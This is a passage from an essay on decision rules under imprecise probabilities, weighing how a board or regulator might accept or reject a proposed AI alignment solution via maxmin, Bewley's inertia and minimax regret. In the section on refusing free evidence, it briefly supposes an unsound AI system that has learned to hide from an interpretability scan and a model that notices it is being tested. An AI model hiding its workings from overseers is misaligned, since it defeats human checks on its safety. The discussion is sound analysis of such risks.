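Mogensen and Thorstad object that such rules give individual committee members too much power. If 99 members put p above 0.3 and one puts it at 0.001, the board may still accept. Whether most of the range favours rejecting depends on the scale used to measure it: 82% of the interval from 0.001 to 0.5 lies above p\* on a linear scale, but only 27% does on a logarithmic one. Choosing a scale also comes close to putting probabilities on probabilities, which, by Savage's argument, reduce to a single number. Mogensen and Thorstad consider avoiding this by denying that any member of the set is the one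 correct probability. A measure of the set's size would then not be a probability that anyone is right. They are not sure how many people this will persuade.

### Bewley's inertia rule

To break the deadlock, the economist Truman Bewley drops the assumption that a chooser can rank every pair of options and adds an *inertia assumption*, under which she keeps the status quo unless she prefers an alternative (*Knightian decision theory. Part I*, 2002). Preferring an alternative means finding it clearly better under every probability distribution in the set, as *Knightian Uncertainty and Expected Utility Theory* (2000) explains.

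The same paper makes this assumption because people who can't rank their options may make a series of inconsistent choices. Under maximality, for instance, a board may deploy a system on Monday and withdraw it on Tuesday, before it has done any good or harm. If each switch lowers utility by 0.1, the board loses 0.2 for nothing, even though the rule permitted each step. Inertia prevents this loss by blocking the first switch.

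Before deployment, the status quo is to leave the system off. The board would deploy only if deploying were better than leaving it off at every p from 0.001 to 0.5. At p = 0.5, deploying has an expected value of −4.5, so the board rejects. Now suppose that another company has the same system, evidence and payoffs, but deployed yesterday. Its status quo is to keep the system running, and it would withdraw the system only if withdrawing were better at every p in the range. At p = 0.001, withdrawing would give up an expected gain of 0.989, so the second company keeps the system running.

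This gets worse after bad news. Suppose a board deployed a system when its probability range was 0.001 to 0.05, where accepting is better throughout. A serious incident then moves the range to between 0.08 and 0.9, so the expected value of keeping the system on runs from +0.12 down to −8.9. Under inertia, the board still keeps it on because running is slightly better than withdrawing at the bottom of the range, even though a board that started with this range would not have deployed it.

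Real cases are more complicated. A deployed system produces new evidence, part of the danger may already have passed, and if nobody can stop the system, there is no decision to make about withdrawing it. The status quo also isn't always clear. When OpenAI was deciding about GPT-6.1 Astra, it could have taken the status quo to be either the models its customers already had or the October release it was planning.

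Stipulating that "system off" always counts as the status quo, even for a system that is already running, would remove the asymmetry. But it would do so by putting the burden of proof on acceptance in advance, as clinical trials do by convention, and the inertia assumption does not justify this.

### Elga's two bets

Elga's objection is to imprecise credences themselves. He imagines that you will receive two offers, one straight after the other, on some proposition H, such as that it will rain tomorrow:

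- Bet A: you lose $10 if H is true and win $15 if it is false.
- Bet B: you win $15 if H is true and lose $10 if it is false.

You know about both offers in advance, you care only about money, and your opinion of H will not change in between. If you take both bets, you win $5 whatever happens.

Anyone with a precise probability x for H will find at least one of the bets attractive. Bet A's expected value is 15 − 25x, which is positive when x is below 0.6, and Bet B's is 25x − 10, which is positive when x is above 0.4. But if your credence in H is the interval from 0.1 to 0.8, Bet A's expected value runs from −$5 to +$12.50 and Bet B's from −$7.50 to +$10. If you judge the bets one at a time, E-admissibility and maximality permit you to decline each of them, and Bewley's rule, with "no bet" as the status quo, *requires* you to. Under any of these rules you can end up with nothing, even though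 accepting both bets would have guaranteed you $5.

Elga's argument then goes as follows:

1. If a rational agent can have imprecise credences, there must be an acceptable rule for how they constrain her choices.
2. A rational agent in this situation takes at least one of the bets.
3. Every rule for imprecise credences either lets her decline both or has some other unacceptable feature.
4. So a rational agent has precise credences.

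Elga argues mainly for the third premise. He considers a rule that has you bet as though your probability were the midpoint of the interval, 45%. Under that rule, a ticket that pays $100 if H is true is worth exactly $45 to you, which is strange if your evidence is too thin to fix the probability at 45%. Another proposal is that declining Bet A narrows your interval to between 60% and 80%, which makes Bet B attractive. But if choices could change your probabilities this way, putting on a raincoat would make you more confident of rain.

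He also considers proposals in which you plan ahead, or in which a sequence of acts can be irrational even if each act is fine on its own. Both imply that someone who has declined Bet A must not decline Bet B, while someone who was only ever offered Bet B may decline it. Yet the two people have the same beliefs, face the same payoffs and care about nothing else.

Several philosophers reject the second premise. Levi accepted that his rule can allow an agent to decline both bets, and thought it too rigid to require her to use one probability throughout. Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of choices. Elga offers no argument for the premise beyond asking readers to imagine someone declining both bets and to agree that something has gone wrong.

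Chandler points out in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that the agent never chooses between taking both bets and taking neither. She decides on Bet A, and then on Bet B. So although taking both beats taking neither in every state, a simple appeal to dominance does not show that rejecting both is irrational.

The third premise is false as Elga first stated it, as Elga (2012) conceded in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. Maxmin expected utility ranks acts by their lowest expected value. A far-sighted agent who follows this rule can work out that she will take Bet B if she has taken Bet A, and decline it if she hasn't. When she decides on Bet A, she is in effect choosing between a certain $5 and nothing, so she takes both bets.

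Chandler compares the rules more exactly by weakening Elga's second premise to cover only agents who are certain, among other things, that they will choose rationally later and that their opinion of H will stay the same. He proves that maxmin expected utility satisfies the weaker principle and that E-admissibility and maximality violate it. An agent who follows a permissive rule can't foresee her next move, because the rule leaves it open.

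Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, thinks this problem is more fundamental. Suppose somebody shows you a large jar of sweets and asks whether it holds at least 150. You might say yes, but you might as easily have said no. Mahtani argues that people with imprecise credences decide on a whim in the same way whenever a bet's odds fall within their interval. If so, they can't predict their later choices, and the far-sighted reasoning can't begin, whichever rule they are supposed to follow. Her argument applies less to a company's board, which can write a rule into its charter and expect to follow it.

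*Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence* (Roberts 2013) offers another response to the argument, treating imprecise credence as a kind of vagueness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the argument would prove too much if it worked, since it could equally well show that no two goods are ever incomparable.

Elga's argument requires a second bet that pays off when the first one loses. For a board that has accepted a proposed alignment solution, the bet paired with "deploy" would have to gain more than 10 if the solution is unsound and lose less than 1 if it is sound. No bet pays out like that after human extinction, and if a mechanism reliably averted the catastrophe, the solution wouldn't have been unsound in the first place. A board that deploys and then withdraws is a more realistic example of a permitted sequence that loses for certain. Still, Elga's argument shows that permissive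 rules need some supplement once a board has more than one decision to make.

### Whim, paralysis and cluelessness

Even for a single decision, a rule that permits both acts doesn't help the board choose between them. The philosopher Jon Williamson complains that imprecise credences lead to paralysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that being able to represent options as incomparable was one of the reasons for adopting imprecise credences. This reply is fair as a point about belief, and permission to do either thing doesn't stop anyone from acting. But a board could satisfy E-admissibility by tossing a coin over whether to deploy, and most people would want more from a decision rule than that.

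Being undecided in this way is different from being indifferent, because a small improvement breaks a tie but doesn't end indecision. Suppose the developers add a free safeguard that cuts the loss from 10 to 9. A board that had been indifferent would now accept. Under E-admissibility, the board would still be undecided, because p\* rises only from 0.091 to 0.1, which is well inside the range. With the high estimate at 0.5, the loss would have to fall below 1 before the rule required accepting.

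The problem grows when the board counts effects in the distant future. The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two ways of being clueless about them. In the first, we have no more reason to expect good than harm, so we can ignore the effects. For example, holding a door for somebody changes who meets whom for centuries. In the second, which she calls *complex cluelessness*, we have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no good way to weigh them. Andreas Mogensen combined this with maximality in a 2020 paper and argued that, if the long-run effects are unclear enough, the rule doesn't even require a donor to prefer an effective malaria charity to one that grants wishes to sick children.

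Deploying a powerful AI system looks like complex cluelessness. Waiting gives researchers time to find flaws, but it may also let a less careful developer deploy first. When rejecting only postponed a million good years by one year, the break-even probability was one in a million and every expert agreed on rejecting. Now let r be the chance that rejecting ends in a catastrophe of the same size because somebody else deploys an unsound system. If everything else is negligible, accepting is better when p is below r and worse when p is above r. If p and r are each known only to lie between 0.001 and 0.5, E-admissibility and maximality again permit either act, and making the future longer doesn't change this.

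*What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*, a question on an online forum for effective altruists, asks people who don't accept both imprecise probabilities and maximality to explain why. The simpler option is to reject imprecise probabilities, as does a 2026 forum post that shares Elga's title, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*. Its writer agrees with Elga, and so is not worried by the argument that an impartial altruist has no justification for preferring any action to another. But a board that rejects imprecise probabilities must again choose an average.

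The other option is to keep the range of probabilities and change the decision rule, which Levi himself partly did. Elga reports that E-admissibility was only the first stage of Levi's theory. An act also had to meet further conditions, which depend on the chooser's value judgements. A board that cared most about avoiding the worst outcome could use these conditions to reject the alignment solution, and one that cared more about the people who would die while it waited could use them to accept it.

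## Maxmin, or choosing by the worst case

A board that keeps the whole range of probabilities can still get a single answer if it judges each act by its worst case. Two rules do this, and writers often call both "maximin". They give the same answer in the running example but use evidence very differently.

### Worst outcome or worst expected value

*Outcome maximin* means choosing the act whose worst possible outcome is best. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the idea in the 1940s for choosing statistical procedures when there is no basis for assigning probabilities to the states. In the running example, the worst outcome of accepting is −10 and the worst outcome of rejecting is 0, so the board rejects.

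Favourable evidence can't change this verdict. After 3,000 clean tests, or three million, the solution might still be unsound, so the worst outcome of accepting is still −10. The sizes of the payoffs barely matter either. The board would still reject if accepting a sound solution were worth +1,000 and accepting an unsound one were worth −0.01.

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out *maxmin expected utility*, which ranks acts by their lowest expected value over the probability range, in 1989. Accepting is worth 1 − 11p, which falls as p rises, so its lowest value comes at the top of the range, b. The board accepts when

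1 − 11b > 0,

which means when b is below the break-even probability of 1/11. With b at 0.5, the lowest value is −4.5 and the board rejects.

Evidence counts under this rule if it lowers the highest estimate. In the earlier example, a sound solution is four times as likely to pass the test as an unsound one. One pass lowers the highest estimate from 0.5 to 0.2, which isn't enough. A second, independent pass lowers it to about 0.059, and the board accepts. The lowest estimate doesn't affect the decision, so the optimist could move from 0.001 to one in a billion, or up to 0.4, without changing it.

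A bet shows the appeal of the rule. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, describes an urn of 250 blue and green balls in an unknown proportion. Suppose you can bet $1,000 at even odds on either colour. If you allow for every possible proportion, either bet might be a sure loss. But if you toss a coin to choose the colour, your chance of winning is one half whatever the urn contains. Many people would prefer the coin toss to either bet, and Gilboa and Schmeidler made this preference for hedging one of their axioms. Someone who assigns a single probability to blue never prefers the coin toss to both bets.

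When p\* lies inside the range, maxmin expected utility requires the board to reject, whereas E-admissibility and maximality allow it to accept or reject. Unlike Bewley's inertia rule, maxmin also requires a company that is already running the system to reject it.

### Less extreme versions

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring each act by a weighted average of its worst and best results. Let α be the weight on the worst. Applied to outcomes, accepting scores

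α × (−10) + (1 − α) × 1 = 1 − 11α,

so the board accepts if α is below 1/11. The weight has simply taken the place of the probability.

Applied to expected values, Hurwicz's rule gives accepting a score of −4.5α + 0.989(1 − α), which is positive if α is below about 0.18. The same 18% came up when the board averaged its two experts, because the expected value of accepting is a straight line in p. Any weighted average of the values at its two ends is therefore the expected value at some single probability in between. When the alternative has a fixed value, as rejecting does here, a board that uses Hurwicz's rule makes the same decision as one that averages the estimates, though it would describe its weight as caution and not as a belief about which expert is right.

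Under *smooth ambiguity aversion*, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed in 2005, the chooser gives each estimate a weight, as an averager would, but penalises bad expected values more than proportionately before averaging. In a crude version, the board might count expected losses double. The pessimist's −4.5 then counts as −9, and the board rejects if it gives the pessimist more than about a 10% chance of being right, instead of 18%. As the penalty grows without limit, the threshold drops towards zero and the board ends up following maxmin expected utility.

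These versions keep one extreme expert from deciding the outcome. But they bring back the weights that made averaging contentious, and the board must also defend a second number, the degree of caution.

### Rawls's three conditions

The best-known defence of choosing by the worst outcome comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who used it in his theory of justice. He called it a rule of thumb for special circumstances. As Sunstein reports, Rawls named three features that make a situation suitable:

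- the chooser cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or is extremely unsure of them;
- the chooser cares very little about gains above the minimum that the rule guarantees;
- the alternatives have outcomes that "one can hardly accept".

Rawls thought that the case was strongest when all three held to the highest degree.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a version of the precautionary principle under which society should take precautions against the worst case whenever Rawls's three conditions hold. In his example, option A gets you either $100 or a bullet, and option B either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely the bullet is, B looks like the sensible choice. Gardiner thought a reasonable case could be made for applying the principle to climate change and genetically modified crops.

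The first condition roughly fits a proposed alignment solution that nobody has examined much. Sunstein distinguishes pure uncertainty from *bounded* uncertainty, in which the probability lies within a known band. He regards a band from 1% to 99% as close to pure uncertainty and one from 1.99% to 2% as close to ordinary risk. The range from 0.001 to 0.5 is too wide for the board to rely much on any single figure in it. But the condition fits less well as evidence comes in. If every credible estimate were below 0.001, the board would know enough about the odds to use them.

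Whether the second condition holds depends on what the board values. For someone who counts only existing people and accepts Bostrom's figures, a sound solution is worth 1,360 extra years of life per person, so it would be bizarre to say they care very little about the gain. For someone who counts a million years of future generations and expects to lose one year by rejecting, the gain from accepting is a millionth of what is at stake, and the condition fits almost perfectly. The running example falls in between, with a gain that is one-tenth the size of the loss but not negligible.

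Human extinction clearly meets the third condition. But the second and third conditions support rejection only if rejecting guarantees a tolerable minimum, and a rival company's actions might prevent that.

Earlier applications of maxmin are not encouraging either. Sunstein says that the examples of genetically modified crops and nuclear power, which the political theorist Jon Elster had discussed in similar terms, now look badly out of date. Elster's version required the options to have equally good best outcomes, but in the payoff table accepting can yield +1 while rejecting yields 0. The best outcomes would be roughly equal only if rejecting merely postponed the same good future.

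Gardiner also requires the threat to be realistic, so that a fanciful catastrophe can't block everything. Sunstein finds this puzzling, because dismissing an outcome as unrealistic already involves judging its probability. Under outcome maximin, the judgement also makes the decision change abruptly at the cut-off. If the board's cut-off were one in a million, it would reject the solution when the probability of catastrophe was just above that, giving up almost the whole gain of 1, and accept it when the probability was just below, because success would be the only outcome left to consider. Maxmin expected utility doesn't need a separate cut-off, because a tiny probability makes only a tiny difference to the expected value.

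### Preferring false negatives

Worley (2019), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, argues that alignment researchers should, other things being equal, prefer *false negatives* (dismissing a sound alignment scheme) to *false positives* (trusting an unsound one). Worley expects the outcomes of very powerful AI to cluster at two extremes, great success and existential catastrophe, and a false negative only delays the success.

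The paper applies this to the assumptions behind a scheme, choosing the ones that would do the least damage if they turned out false. One example is whether moral facts exist. If they don't, a system built to look for them might settle on an arbitrary principle and impose it on people whose preferences it doesn't fit. If they do, a system built to be open-minded on the question would lose some efficiency but could correct itself. Worley therefore recommends building in scepticism. This is a kind of worst-case reasoning, but it concerns how to design a solution, which comes before deciding whether to accept it.

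By itself, the difference in stakes doesn't support ignoring probabilities. It supports a low break-even probability, which a board maximising expected value would already have. "Other things being equal" also leaves open how many false negatives are worth accepting to prevent one false positive. Suppose the board is choosing between two review procedures. A lenient review approves 80% of sound solutions and 10% of unsound ones, and a strict review approves 50% of sound solutions and 4% of unsound ones. With the running example's payoffs, their expected values are:

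| Policy | p = 0.001 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient review | +0.80 | +0.62 | −0.10 |
| Strict review | +0.50 | +0.41 | +0.05 |
| Never accept | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At p = 0.1 the lenient review is clearly better, even though it lets through more than twice as many unsound solutions. It is worse only if p is high. Under maxmin expected utility, the board picks the strict review because it has the highest expected utility when p is at the top of its range. Under outcome maximin, the board never accepts any solution, because even the strict review might let a catastrophe through.

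So Worley's preference fits maxmin expected utility quite well, and the table shows that the rule doesn't always prevent a board from acting. When the highest estimate is 0.5, a board that would reject the solution outright can still approve a good enough procedure for examining it.

The argument also depends on a false negative doing little harm. Worley assumes that somebody will eventually build very powerful AI, and that ignoring a scheme only causes a delay. If the scheme was the best one available and a less careful developer goes ahead with a worse one, the false negative leads to the catastrophe the policy aims to prevent.

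### Harsanyi's objection and Sunstein's replies

The economist John Harsanyi attacked Rawls's use of maximin in 1975. He imagined someone in New York choosing between a dull, badly paid job there and a much better one in Chicago. The Chicago job requires a flight, and the plane might crash. Someone who follows outcome maximin has to take the dull job, however safe flying is. Richard Musgrave, another of Rawls's critics, argued that people would choose by maximin only if their aversion to risk were infinite, and most people would give up some security for a large enough gain.

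Sunstein thinks the charge of infinite risk aversion is wrong when the uncertainty is pure, because risk aversion is an attitude to gambles with known odds, and under pure uncertainty the odds are unknown. The passenger to Chicago knows that crashes are rare, so this isn't the kind of case Rawls had in mind. But Sunstein grants that a version of the objection works for bounded uncertainty. If the chance of disaster is somewhere between 0.02% and 0.05%, outcome maximin would still require giving up almost anything to eliminate it.

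That concession matters for alignment because boards will normally have a range of estimates, but it counts against only outcome maximin. With p between 0.0002 and 0.0005 in the running example, the lowest expected value of accepting is about +0.99. A board using maxmin expected utility therefore accepts, as Harsanyi would, while a board using outcome maximin rejects.

Milton Friedman, following Savage, denied that there is any uncertainty of the kind Rawls needs, since people's choices reveal the probabilities they act on. On this view, a board that rejects behaves as though p were above 0.091. Sunstein answers that an observer could also work out probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but that this doesn't show the dogs never face uncertainty. The same goes for the board, and the 0.091 may be only an outsider's way of describing its rejection.

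Sunstein also discusses the objection that the argument for maximin is trivial. If a precaution requires giving up almost nothing, nobody needs a special rule to recommend it. If it requires giving up a lot, people care about the loss, so Rawls's second condition fails. Sunstein ranks this as the weakest of four objections, but for alignment it may be the most damaging. People who want to deploy say that waiting will lead to deaths, while those who want to wait say that we would lose little by it. Once they agree on how much waiting would lose, Rawls's conditions add little.

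He thinks the strongest objection is that pure uncertainty is rare, since regulators can usually at least put a probability within a range, such as 1% to 5%. Maxmin expected utility survives this objection too, because it is designed to use a range of probabilities.

Sunstein ends up asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much we would give up to avoid it, rather than applying a fixed rule. Suppose one option leads to +10 or −5 and another to +15 or −6. Maximin favours the first because its worst case is better. That is a good reason to choose it if the drop from −5 to −6 is a matter of life and death, but a poor one if that drop hardly matters and the difference between 10 and 15 is large.

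With the running example's payoffs, accepting could make things 10 worse or 1 better, so Sunstein's questions favour rejecting, but they favour accepting with Bostrom's payoffs. This balancing works when one side is much larger than the other and the probabilities are unknown. It can't take into account a fall in p from 0.5 to 0.01, which developers of alignment solutions spend years trying to achieve.

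### When rejecting can also end in catastrophe

So far in the running example, rejecting has been worth 0. But rejecting could end in an equally bad catastrophe, through a rival or some other danger that a sound solution would have removed. If r is again the chance of that, rejecting is worth −10r.

Under outcome maximin the two acts now tie, because the worst outcome of each is −10. An obvious way to break the tie is to compare the next-worst outcomes, +1 for accepting and 0 for rejecting, in which case the board accepts whatever the probabilities. Adding a one-in-a-billion chance that rejecting ends in catastrophe therefore switches the board from always rejecting to always accepting. A rule this sensitive to whether somebody has thought of a remote possibility is not much use when accepting and rejecting could both end badly.

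Maxmin expected utility does better. The board compares the lowest expected value of accepting, 1 − 11b, with the lowest expected value of rejecting, which is −10 times the highest estimate of r. Suppose estimates of r run from 0.01 to 0.2. Rejecting then has a lowest value of −2, and the answer depends on how high the estimates of p go:

| Highest estimate of p | Lowest value of accepting | Lowest value of rejecting | Verdict |
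|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −4.5 | −2 | Reject |
| 0.3 | −2.3 | −2 | Reject |
| 0.25 | −1.75 | −2 | Accept |
| 0.15 | −0.65 | −2 | Accept |

The verdict changes at a probability of 3/11, or about 0.27, three times the original break-even probability. The board in effect compares the two highest estimates, with a small bonus for accepting because a sound solution brings a gain. The lowest estimates, 0.001 for accepting and 0.01 for rejecting, do not affect the verdict.

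The two highest estimates may come from experts with incompatible views. Suppose one expert thinks the solution is rather dangerous (p = 0.25) and rivals are harmless (r = 0.01), while another thinks the solution is fine (p = 0.001) and rivals are dangerous (r = 0.2). The board compares the first expert's −1.75 for accepting with the second expert's −2 for rejecting, and accepts. Yet if the first expert is right, rejecting is worth −0.1, far better than accepting. Minimax regret avoids this mismatch by comparing both acts under the same assumptions.

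Time adds another complication, since the board can wait and accept later. In one simple model of when to deploy superintelligence, the only goal is for humanity to survive and reach a good future. Each year of waiting carries a background risk d of extinction from other causes, but safety research also removes a fraction g of the risk p that the system is unsound. Waiting one more year raises the chance of success by about g × p and lowers it by about d × (1 − p). The two are equal when

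p = d / (d + g).

If the background risk is 0.1% a year and research removes 10% of the deployment risk each year, the board should wait until p is down to about 1%. If the background risk is 1% a year, the board should deploy when p is down to about 9%.

A government that fears losing a nuclear war might use the higher figure for itself even if the danger to humanity as a whole is much lower. It would then deploy too early from everyone else's point of view, and a new safety technique can make things worse. If publishing the technique lowers the risk from deployment from 12% to 5%, the government deploys, and humanity faces a 5% risk when it would have been better to wait until the risk fell to 1%.

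Worst-case reasoning makes the board in this model more willing to deploy, because the board is as pessimistic about waiting as about deploying. Suppose the background risk might be anywhere from 0.1% to 1% a year and the rate of progress anywhere from 2% to 10%. The worst case for waiting combines the highest risk with the slowest progress, so the threshold is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.02), or 33%. The board would therefore deploy if its highest estimate of p were 30%.

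### Refusing free evidence

A chooser with a single probability distribution never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence, since she can always ignore it. This is not guaranteed under maxmin expected utility.

Suppose every expert agrees that p is 0.05. Accepting has an expected value of 0.45, and the board is about to accept. Then somebody offers a free scan of the system's internal workings, which comes out either quiet or noisy. The experts disagree about what it means:

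- On the first theory, an unsound system gives a noisy scan 80% of the time and a sound one gives a quiet scan 80% of the time.
- On the second theory, an unsound system has learned to hide, so it gives a quiet scan 80% of the time, and a sound one gives a noisy scan 80% of the time.

If the scan is noisy, the first theory puts the catastrophe probability at

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.174,

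and the second puts it at 0.013. If the scan is quiet, the two theories swap places. Either way, the range spreads from a single value of 0.05 to between 0.013 and 0.174. At the top of that range accepting has an expected value of about −0.91, so the board rejects.

The board can predict that if it looks at the scan it will reject, whatever the scan shows, and get 0 instead of an expected 0.45. By its present standards, it should therefore refuse to look. Even if it looks with a plan to accept regardless, it will abandon that plan once it sees the result. A board that gave the two theories equal weight would avoid this problem, because it would treat the scan as uninformative and accept as before.

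This result is awkward for the rule because two camps in AI safety often read the same evidence in opposite ways. One example is a clean test record when the model may have noticed it was being tested.

One of the two standard remedies is for the board to commit in advance to the plan that looks best before the scan. But then it may have to deploy even when its own rule, applied to what it knows after the scan, favours rejecting.

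The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider took the other route in 2003. They restricted the sets of probabilities so that a chooser's later choices always match its plans. In the example, the board would have to allow from the start for the possibility that the scan will be bad news whatever it shows, which puts its highest estimate at 0.174. It would then reject both before and after the scan. Its choices are consistent, but 0.174 is higher than any expert's estimate, and the board still loses the 0.45.

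### A regulator who knows less than the developer

Worst-case reasoning gives more definite advice when the board is a government and the developer knows more about the system than the government does. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) model this situation in *Robust Technology Regulation*. A firm raises a technology's level, which might stand for the amount of research or the extent of deployment, and cannot lower it again. A higher level is better for society if the technology is beneficial and worse if it is harmful. The regulator and the firm both learn as the level rises, but the firm learns at least as much as the regulator. The firm is also more willing to take risks, perhaps because it doesn't bear all the harm or because it is in a race.

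The regulator can tax the firm, subsidise it or stop it from going further, and can change this policy as the regulator learns more. It assigns a probability to the technology being beneficial, but has no idea what else the firm might learn. So it chooses the policy with the best guarantee, meaning the highest expected value for society if the firm learns in the least favourable way. A stronger guarantee also covers every degree of risk-taking that the model allows the firm.

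The best policy turns out to be simple. The firm pays no extra tax for raising the level until it reaches a hard limit, and nothing beyond the limit is allowed. The limit is the level at which the regulator would stop if it ran the technology itself, and it moves as the regulator becomes more or less optimistic. (An earlier draft added a fixed fee for taking part. The regulator in that draft valued the revenue, and in the November 2025 version it doesn't, so the fee has gone.)

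The proof has two steps. First, no policy can guarantee more than the regulator would get by controlling the technology directly, because the firm might know nothing extra. Second, the hard limit guarantees at least that much. If the firm goes to the limit, it reaches the level the regulator would have chosen. If the firm stops early, it must have learned something bad. A regulator with the same information would have even more reason to stop, because it dislikes risk more, so society gains from the early stop.

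A tax without a limit can do far worse, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that at level l society gains l if the technology is beneficial and loses l + l² if it is harmful, while the firm gains l or loses l. Everyone starts out 80% confident that the technology is beneficial. The regulator charges the firm 0.8 per unit. The firm would then need to be more than 90% confident to go ahead, so it doesn't start, and the tax seems to work.

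Now suppose the firm runs some private tests. It either discovers that the technology is harmful and stops, or finds nothing and becomes 91% confident. In the second case it goes as far as it can. If the highest possible level is 100, the expected value for society is then

0.91 × 100 − 0.09 × (100 + 10,000) = −818.

If the highest level is 1,000, it is about −89,000. A higher tax only raises the confidence the firm needs, and a tax of 1 or more would stop even a firm that knew the technology was beneficial. With a hard limit and no tax, the regulator would set the limit at 1.5, and society could expect at least 0.45 no matter how the firm learned.

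Koh and Sanguanmoo call this pattern *weak optimism*. The firm hears no bad news and becomes just confident enough to continue, at a point where the regulator would still want to stop. The two prove that weak optimism is the worst case for a broad class of policies when the regulator isn't learning. If the firm's appetite for risk is also unknown, and the possible harm outgrows the possible benefit as the technology advances, then every policy without a hard limit has an unboundedly bad worst case.

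In the model, a firm that learns a little can do more harm than one that learns nothing, because the absence of a disaster so far encourages it to go on. This bears on a common argument for gradual deployment. Sam Altman of OpenAI, for example, has said that the best way to make an AI system safe is to release it step by step and learn from experience.

Koh and Sanguanmoo compare their policy to the "regulatory sandboxes" in which financial start-ups can try products on a limited number of customers, and to drug trials that enrol more people in each phase. In some sandboxes, regulators have become promoters of the firms inside, which works like a subsidy. This is a mistake in the model, because a firm that earns a bonus for reaching the limit has less reason to stop when it gets bad news.

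The hard limit also avoids the problem of abandoned plans, because the regulator has no reason to replace it at any stage, whether the firm has stopped or carried on. If the technology has a finite number of levels, the hard limit is the only policy that has the stronger guarantee and that a regulator would stick to without being forced.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, extend the result to cases where people also learn by waiting, as when a side effect takes years to appear. The best policy is then a cap on how far the technology may advance in each period, which the regulator again adjusts as it learns. A firm might stay below the cap, because going slowly lets it stop at a low level if bad news arrives later. The same result holds if time allows researchers to make a harmful technology safe.

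These results depend on being able to raise the level in steps. Many proposed alignment solutions are for systems that nobody could stop once they were running. For those, the only levels may be "off" and "on", in which case a hard limit amounts to accepting or rejecting the solution.

The models also don't settle the dispute over p, because the regulator applies worst-case reasoning only to the firm. It uses a single probability for the technology itself and maximises expected value. In the example with invented numbers, a regulator who puts the chance of harm at 0.5 would set the limit at 0, and one who puts it at 0.001 would set it at 499. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave the choice of limits to democratic deliberation.

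## Minimax regret, or choosing by the worst shortfall

Minimax regret, unlike maxmin expected utility, compares the acts under one expert's assumptions at a time. An act's *regret* in a given state is the difference between its payoff and the payoff of the best available act in that state. The board chooses the act whose largest regret is smallest.

Suppose again that one expert thinks the solution is dangerous and rivals are nearly harmless (p = 0.25 and r = 0.01, where r is the chance that rejecting ends in an equally bad catastrophe). For this expert, accepting is worth −1.75 and rejecting −0.1. A second expert thinks that both are dangerous (p = 0.2 and r = 0.2), which makes accepting worth −1.2 and rejecting −2. Under maxmin expected utility the board accepts, because the worst value for accepting is −1.75 and the worst for rejecting is −2. Under minimax regret it rejects, because accepting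 falls 1.65 short of the better act if the first expert is right, while rejecting falls only 0.8 short if the second is.

### Savage's rule

Savage set out the rule in 1951, in a review of Wald's work on statistical decisions. In its original form it uses no probabilities. If rejecting is again worth 0 whatever happens, the running example gives these regrets:

| | Regret if sound | Regret if unsound | Largest regret |
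|---|---|---|---|
| **Accept** | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| **Reject** | 1 | 0 | 1 |

So the board rejects. In general, the largest regret is L from accepting and B from rejecting, so the board accepts only if B exceeds L.

A board that maximised expected value and thought the two states equally likely would do the same. With two acts and two states, a board using Savage's rule therefore still acts on a view about p, as though the solution had a 50% chance of failing, whatever the tests have shown. Still, the rule is less extreme than outcome maximin, since the board would accept if a sound solution were worth +1,000 and an unsound one −0.01.

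Manski explains the difference between the rules with two medical treatments, A and B, whose average results are known only within bounds. Suppose A cures between 50% and 60% of patients, B cures between 45% and 90%, and everyone must get the same treatment. A planner who uses maximin compares only the lower bounds and picks A. A planner who uses minimax regret compares how far each treatment might fall behind the other. A could fall behind by up to 40 percentage points (90 minus 50) and B by up to 15 (60 minus 45), so this planner picks B.

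Maximin also does badly when one scenario is terrible whatever anybody does. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, point out that a planner who looks only at worst outcomes will choose whatever does slightly better in that scenario, even if this gives up large improvements in all the others. Regret leaves out the part of the cost that no choice could have avoided. They also compared the rules on random problems that had two equally likely scenarios, three options, and costs drawn between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 when choosing by worst cost and 0.329 when choosing by worst regret. The advantage is modest, and these problems bear little resemblance to a real decision.

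In *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage* (2023), Manski defends the rule by arguing that the largest regret measures how much a decision suffers from not knowing the true state. If it is small, the decision is close to the best one whatever the true state is. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, suggests thinking of the largest regret as a bill, the most a policymaker might have to pay if it had to compensate people for every wrong decision. Opocher admits that the bill may be imaginary, for instance because the mistake can't be identified. Rejecting a sound alignment solution would be a mistake that no one could identify.

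### Regret and the two kinds of error

The rule also applies to procedures for reviewing solutions. Manski showed in 2007 that a procedure's regret in a given state is the probability that it leads to the wrong choice, multiplied by what that mistake costs. Take the lenient review that approves 80% of sound solutions and 10% of unsound ones, and the strict review that approves 50% and 4%:

| Policy | Regret if sound | Regret if unsound | Largest regret |
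|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient review | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 1 |
| Strict review | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.04 × 10 = 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Never accept | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The board picks the strict review.

Conventional hypothesis tests don't take these losses into account. Researchers usually fix the chance of wrongly abandoning the status quo at 5% and tolerate a 10% to 20% chance of wrongly keeping it. Manski and Aleksey Tetenov objected in 2016 that the theory of testing neither justifies those figures nor ties them to how much harm each error does. Under the convention, a test has the same 5% chance of approving an unsound alignment solution whether the resulting loss is 10 or 100, though its regret in that state is 0.5 in the first case and 5 in the second.

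### The midpoint rule

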